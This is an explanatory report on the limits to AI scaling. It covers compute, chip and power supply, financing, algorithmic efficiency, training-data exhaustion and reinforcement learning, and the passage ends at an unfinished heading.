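OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it had a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together had less than half. The rest served other developers, cloud customers and systems such as Instagram's recommendation algorithm. These shares are rough. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips, so Google DeepMind alone might have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

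The table follows two laboratories that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples.

| Years elapsed | Laboratories' compute | World compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| 2 | 16 | 45 | 36% |
| 3 | 64 | 135 | 47% |
| 4 | 256 | 405 | 63% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,215 | 84% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 3,645 | impossible |

In the sixth year, the two laboratories would need more chips than exist. The limit could arrive sooner, because the world's stock of chips cannot keep tripling every year for long if sales grow only by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the stock also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the laboratories would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

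Once AI laboratories use a large share of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then mean multiplying total spending by about 2.7 every year, even if chips continued to improve by 49% a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current output. As Epoch AI argues, this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, frontier compute will probably grow more slowly from around the end of the decade. It could keep growing even with constant spending, because companies would add chips every year and each year's chips would be better.

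### Chips and memory

Manufacturers cannot currently meet the demand for chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production overtook electricity in 2026 as the tightest constraint on new compute. Manufacturers make an AI chip by packaging a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

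The constraint has moved between these parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from industry analysts. By May 2026, CNAS described the packaging bottleneck as largely easing, though not everywhere. A packaging shortage had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

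Memory supply is harder to expand. The four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory made for 2025, so they could not get much more by outbidding other buyers. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production, so they could still take capacity from phone makers. But logic capacity is getting scarcer too. TSMC's most advanced established production lines have run at or above full capacity since late 2025, and customers have booked its next generation through 2028.

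New factories take two to four years to build, and their owners have good reasons for caution. Memory makers have gone bankrupt after earlier booms, and the survivors cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that it would be a disaster for the company if it built too much and demand then vanished. He expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027. The head of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. Suppliers have an interest in exaggerating demand, but prices support their claims. CNAS reports that some prices for ordinary computer memory rose by more than 600% in 2025. It also reports that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper.

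A chip shortage therefore delays growth and makes it more expensive, but does not stop it. The supply of some chips is still growing quickly. Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled the total computing power of its TPU chip shipments from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

### Electricity and construction

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling, networking and other data centre equipment roughly double that. Chips have become more energy-efficient about as fast as they have become cheaper per operation, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as before, and electricity demand rises with spending.

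The largest grids can support the next few years of growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American power generation and 2.5% of China's, but it would be about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The problem is connecting so much demand to the grid in the few places where companies want to build.

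Growth would be harder to sustain in later years, when electricity could again become the tightest limit. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5 times a year and chips become a third more efficient every year, AI's electricity use has to grow about 1.9 times a year, or more than twentyfold in five years. If the electricity supply only tripled in that time, compute could grow about twelvefold, instead of the nearly hundredfold that 2.5 times a year would give. A shortage of electricity would slow growth for longer than a shortage of packaging, because companies would have to add power stations and transmission lines at the same pace as chips.

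Construction mostly delays growth in computing power. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, with a range of one to 3.6 years among the sites that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* tracked in 2025. These times are approximate because researchers infer the dates from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Growth can still be exponential despite a two-year wait if developers keep starting larger projects before they need them. Between August 2024 and mid-2026, the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months. Electrical capacity doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. By November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which implies a slower doubling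 time of about eleven months.

### Money

To buy large amounts of compute, companies need either revenue or people willing to lend against it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates from company statements and press reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The two companies' figures are not entirely comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye add that growth may have slowed during 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

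Much of this income goes to compute. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and the facilities behind it, an annual rate close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, triple its spending in 2025. Revenue can support this growth if it keeps tripling every year, but You and Bye point out that the industry would then be as large as today's world economy in about six years. The growth will therefore slow unless AI transforms the economy in that time.

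The laboratories rent most of their machines, so others pay for construction. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the spending would overtake the cash around the third quarter. The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but they can no longer pay for continued growth out of operating cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

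They are making up the difference with debt, new shares and leases. The investment firm PIMCO counts $822 billion in future lease payments that the cloud companies have promised but not yet recorded on their balance sheets.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as its example. In November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it, including $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that sum. The largest group of guaranteed lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while lenders without the guarantee, who are also last in line for repayment, demanded 8.5%.

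Trouble could also spread through the same arrangement. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major customer and at the same time owe lenders as much as $29 billion. According to PIMCO, the recent run of very large bond issues is already starting to test how much long-term AI debt investors will accept.

Lenders who lose confidence can withdraw from new projects within weeks, which could end the present rate of growth in computing power. A chip shortage would only delay growth, because the late factories would still open. The present rate could also end without a crisis if spending levels off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030. If that forecast is right and chips improve at their recent rate, the computing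 power sold each year will double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. However, analysts have been too cautious before, and their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

### Checking a forecast made in 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. They examined the limits set by electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delay as chips exchange results), and expected power and chips to be the tightest.

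Events have supported the forecast on hardware. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back chip production, as expected, and manufacturers expanded both. The forecast was that a single site could have between one and five gigawatts by 2030, and the largest sites were already approaching one gigawatt in 2026. If Colossus 2 ran at 30% of its peak speed for 8.6 months, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations, a tenth of the forecast amount. To build a site ten times as large by early 2030, developers would have to double the size about every eleven months, the same pace as from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. They could also combine several sites.

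The forecast covered the technical inputs. It did not address whether investors would keep paying, which is now more doubtful, or predict that anyone would choose to use so much compute for one training run. A laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers, do reinforcement learning or run thousands of smaller experiments, and the known training runs of 2026 are far smaller than that year's largest data centres would allow.

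## Getting more capability from the same computing power

Developers can build leading models without using the full capacity of their largest data centres, partly because they now get more capability from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find a better network design or training procedure, and many estimates also count better training data.

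### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers usually measure this progress by fixing a level of capability and tracking the compute needed to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from image recognition. Matching the performance of AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, took 1/44 as much compute in 2019 as it had in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 15 months.

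If an old method needs C operations to reach some result and a new method needs only C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. Multiplying this gain by the physical compute gives "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed with the old method for the same result. The table shows a laboratory that quadruples its compute and triples its efficiency every year.

| Years elapsed | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
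|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 |

With a scaling exponent of 0.175, the extra chips alone would cut the reducible loss by about 22% a year, and chips and methods together would cut it by about 35%. If the laboratory stopped buying chips after year 3, its effective compute would still triple every year, as long as its researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, which is often false.

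### Estimates from past models

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used data from hundreds of language models to make what is now the standard historical estimate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is an efficiency gain of 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the whole period.

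Newer models had both better algorithms and far more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects in the historical data behind this estimate. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. Efficiency would then have slightly more than doubled each year.

Ho returned to the question in December 2025 with a measure that covers finished models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score almost nothing and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.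 Epoch AI's article of the same name compares this with chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. The ECI uses the same method.

Ho and colleagues put models from different years on one scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Part of the difference from the 2024 figure is probably because their estimate is based on benchmark scores, which reflect reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, while the 2024 figure is based only on pretraining performance.

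### Why followers improve faster than leaders

Estimates are much higher for how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The median line implied a 16-fold gain a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement implied a 57-fold gain.

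A critic on the discussion site LessWrong objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both models were widely thought to have been easy to beat because their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient training. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause.

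The critic's other complaint, that the method is unstable, is harder to answer. The line for one capability level implied a gain of about 30,000 times a year, based on six models released within seven months, while another implied only a twofold gain. The method may also overestimate gains, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and reasoning models move part of their computing from training to inference. The author forecast a 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The critic forecast about 13-fold for a single capability level, so the two disagreed more about the quality of the evidence than about the speed of catching up.

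Developers who are catching up have advantages that the leader lacks. They know that the goal is reachable, they may be able to read how someone else reached it, and they can distil the stronger model. A high catch-up rate is therefore good evidence that machine learning is becoming a commodity, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will build something better.

Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure, because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times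 as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

### Which inventions produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions by ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it gets. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

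Most of the components made little difference. Newer activation functions (which turn each unit's input into its output) and newer ways of marking the order of tokens brought small savings. The choice among common learning-rate schedules hardly mattered. Better normalisation (which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) and better optimizers (which adjust the weights) each saved more, but still less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

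That leaves most of the historical 22,000-fold gain unexplained. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM, the usual design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can refer directly to every earlier token. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. The researchers estimated that it was about 77-fold for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

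A slightly larger scaling exponent is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, and the two perform equally well at some starting scale. With 1,000 times the starting compute, the new method matches the old one running on about 4,000 times the starting compute, a fourfold gain. With a million times the starting compute, the gain is about 16-fold, even though the new method itself has not changed.

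Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of computation for training a notable model in 2023, and divided the efficiency gain since 2012 among its sources.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
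| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions may explain the gap. The extrapolation may also be wrong, since it runs from tiny models to much larger ones and is sensitive to the measured exponents. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers, and equal effort might have made LSTMs look better. The study did not test the effect of training data. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design, in a comparison that starts in 2019, after the Transformer was introduced.

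The finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. It means that large developers have benefited most. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is small, algorithmic efficiency might have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

It also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any scale. A developer who trains such models with more compute every year could report a 63% yearly efficiency gain relative to LSTMs but no yearly gain relative to ordinary Transformers.

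### Would efficiency keep improving without more compute?

If most new methods help only in larger training runs, a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

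Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion by treating investment in compute as a source of better algorithms. In their model, the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double. But they assume that software progress can't keep accelerating by itself.

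One reply, raised as a possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their employers were planning them. If so, the same researchers might have found other methods had compute stayed fixed. Davidson adds that the distortion is small when a company compares its methods over a single year. In his example, the company could run its 2026 methods with the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods then needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, the gain would be 2.5 times instead of 3.3, so most of it would remain. His numbers are illustrative, and he calls on AI companies to publish the real ones.

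### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can watch algorithms improve in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a public collection of web text. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest training run wins. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

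In April 2026 METR classified every record by the depth and origin of its idea. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, together produced a speedup of about 21-fold. Methods that contestants took directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adapted methods 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the 31-fold gain therefore came from catching up with existing research, which is one reason not to treat it as a rate of progress at the frontier.

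Only one of the first 20 records used a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The early one was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So a method from a tiny contest can work at full scale, but a contest with a fixed model size would miss methods that only help larger models.

The speedup also includes gains from making the chips do the same arithmetic faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, uses the contest to measure how quickly the amount of arithmetic needed has fallen. Starting from GPT-2's original training in 2019, that analysis and a separate one by Whitfill both find that it has fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

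Further records take considerable work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human labour, most of it on ideas that failed. By then, contestants had reached a 33-fold speedup, or about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, these would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. AI agents are joining in. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record on a version of the contest about optimizers.

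### Anthropic's training compute

The best evidence about efficiency at the frontier comes from Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the early 2020s, so these Claude models used less than five times as much computation. If training computation had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased 125 times in three years.

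A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 90 days on about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. That many H100s would be roughly 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not leave out later training. But "most" models need not include the largest, and in the same discussion the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more computation. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks the company used half as many chips as he had assumed and a slower, more precise number format. Those changes would cut his estimate to about a quarter.

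Errors of this size affect estimates of algorithmic progress, because outsiders usually calculate efficiency as the capability that compute does not explain. If a model used a quarter of the compute they assumed, its efficiency was four times as high as they thought. Correcting this would raise an estimated gain of sixfold a year over three years to about 9.5-fold a year. If they had also overestimated the older models' compute by the same factor, the yearly rate would not change.

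Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. He also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* offers an outsider's guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

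These findings weaken the claim that better algorithms require ever larger training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run. But the findings do not show that Anthropic could have used less computing power overall. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data. A company can also distil a large model into a smaller one, whose own operation count leaves out most of the computation used to produce it. Nesov suspects that Anthropic did this with one of its Opus models.

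The disclosure also matters for regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, but a model below that threshold can evidently be among the best in the world. Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency keeps improving, any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models each year.

### Whether the gains can run out

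Efficiency gains for any single capability must eventually slow. Suppose that training a model to have some capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that efficiency improves sixfold every year. After twenty years, training would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which one H100 could perform in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, training would take about half a minute on one chip. Neither is believable for a model with today's broad knowledge, because a network has to process a large amount of material to learn it. Efficiency can keep improving for longer at the frontier, where each new capability takes a lot of computation at first.

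The field's history gives some reason to expect uneven progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the Transformer made a huge difference and describes the later change to Chinchilla's scaling rule as the correction of a mistake. Developers can't make that same correction again. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the next invention as important as the Transformer might look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so researchers with too little compute could miss it.

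But large gains continued after the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times more pretraining compute, although those models cost more to run. Anthropic's record suggests that algorithms were still improving quickly in 2026, in training runs thousands of times larger than the typical 2023 run in Gundlach's study. There is no sign yet that researchers have run out of improvements, but twenty years of steady gains would probably require several more inventions as important as the Transformer or reasoning models.

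## Training data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the efficiency that developers have gained from better training data came from scraping more of the internet and filtering it well. Patel and Han warn that this kind of progress would stall if developers ran short of text and synthetic data proved a poor replacement. Developers have also turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which need far less human writing but have their own limits.

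### The forecast that text will run out

The standard forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each and about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but a developer can use that part several times. After both adjustments, the stock provides about 400 trillion tokens of training.

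The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in under four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated that the stock would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. The range is narrow because demand grows so fast that a stock ten times as large as they thought would last only about two and a half years longer.

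New writing adds little to the supply of training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, fourfold compute calls for twice as much data. After ten years at these rates, the web would be a third larger, but the ideal training set would be about a thousand times larger. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text, medical data and languages other than English as already in acutely short supply.

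At the end of 2026, there is no public sign that a lack of text has stopped pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year than before. But developers keep the size of their training sets secret, and they may be closer to the limit than the compute figures suggest. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 20 tokens per parameter and expected models to use up the stock of text in training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, a 500th of that amount. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, but about 180 trillion at 100 times that ratio, which is Patel and Han's upper figure for current leading models. Since 180 trillion tokens is nearly half the stock, the forecast could still come true on time even though training runs have stayed smaller than expected.

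### Repeating data and learning more from it

The forecast already counts several passes over the same text, so repetition can postpone the date only if it works better than expected. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that repetition helps, though each further pass helps less, and that adding computer code to the text lets developers scale about twice as far. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the 2023 result as up to four passes with almost no loss.

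Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of each repeated token against fresh text. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on between 1 and 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes when it saw 300. The extra loss, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, depended almost entirely on one quantity:

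z = (R − 1) · N/U

Here R is the number of passes over the data, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens in the data. A model with a billion parameters that makes five passes over 20 billion tokens has a z of 0.2. Making the model ten times as large raises z to 2 and makes the penalty about 12 times as high. In a separate set of runs on a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Past a certain point, extra compute made the models worse, no matter how Chai and Xiong divided it between model size and passes.

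Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. Using 200 million tokens, they found that the usual methods overfit: the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. They reduced this by increasing weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the two changes together could match the best result of the usual methods with about a fifth of the data. Running several models takes more compute, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

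These methods need less text but more compute, which is growing quickly while the supply of text is not. A fivefold saving in text equals about two years of growth in training sets at the old rate. It is uncertain whether the saving would hold at full scale, because leading models train on at least tens of thousands of times as much text as Kim and colleagues used. Research continues in a contest called slowrun, which gives contestants 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute. It is a counterpart to the NanoGPT speedrun.

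### Other media, private text and synthetic data

Images and video add little training data for their file size. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and all the video to about 1,350 trillion. Even if all these tokens were as useful as good text, they would support less than two more years of growth at 2.4 times a year. Social media and private messages might hold a quadrillion tokens each, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and several companies each hold only part of the material. Paying people to write more is hardly practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

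Models can write far more cheaply than people and can produce enough text for training. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses information about how people write, and its text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check it and discard the errors. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed mixed evidence on whether it works for ordinary prose. Patel and Han report wide use of synthetic data at the large laboratories, but did not test how well it replaces human text.

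### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning lets a developer train a model on a problem without having a worked solution for the model to imitate. A mathematics problem needs only its final answer, and a programming task needs only a set of tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used a typical version of the method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They took problems from a collection of 53,000 and had the model write 16 solutions to each one, including its reasoning. A program rewarded each solution according to whether its answer was right. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then adjusted the model's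 weights to make above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model does more of whatever leads to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

When all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they removed problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. As models improve, developers need a continuing supply of harder problems, so this method also faces a data shortage.

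It also needs automatic scoring, because there are too many answers to mark by hand. The standard batch in these experiments was 768 solutions, and the longest run had 7,400 rounds. Even at the standard batch size, that makes 5.7 million solutions. A person who spent five minutes marking each one would need more than 200 working years.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for how much the model learns. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then be told only whether its answer is right. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

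### How longer reasoning improves accuracy

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it answers immediately, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. When it writes out its reasoning first, it can store intermediate results in the text, detect a mistake and try another approach.

Repeated attempts are more useful when a model can check its answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If it makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a correct solution, its chance of success rises to 83%. If it can't recognise one and picks an attempt at random, the chance stays at 20%.

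Ord found that using 100 times as much inference compute often raises a model's score on a reasoning test from about 20% to 80%. The pattern appeared on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, and on ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles. Between those scores, each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore adds about 30 percentage points. Some models' scores level off below 80% on some tests.

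In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy somewhat even when the reasoning stayed the same length. According to Ord, it helped more by enabling the models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. An S-curve fitted their results better than the power law used for pretraining:

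R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is its starting score and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at about 2, close to one of the fitted values, the model makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times, after which more training of the same kind adds almost nothing.

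The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the model's performance over the next 50,000. This tested the curve over only one doubling of compute. Any such curve must level off because a score cannot exceed 100%, but their best method had a ceiling of 61%.

The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, calls model size the factor with the greatest effect.

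Better pretraining may raise the ceiling in the same way. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If so, a developer who reaches the ceiling can get further gains by starting again from a better pretrained model.

### Whether the gains were a one-off

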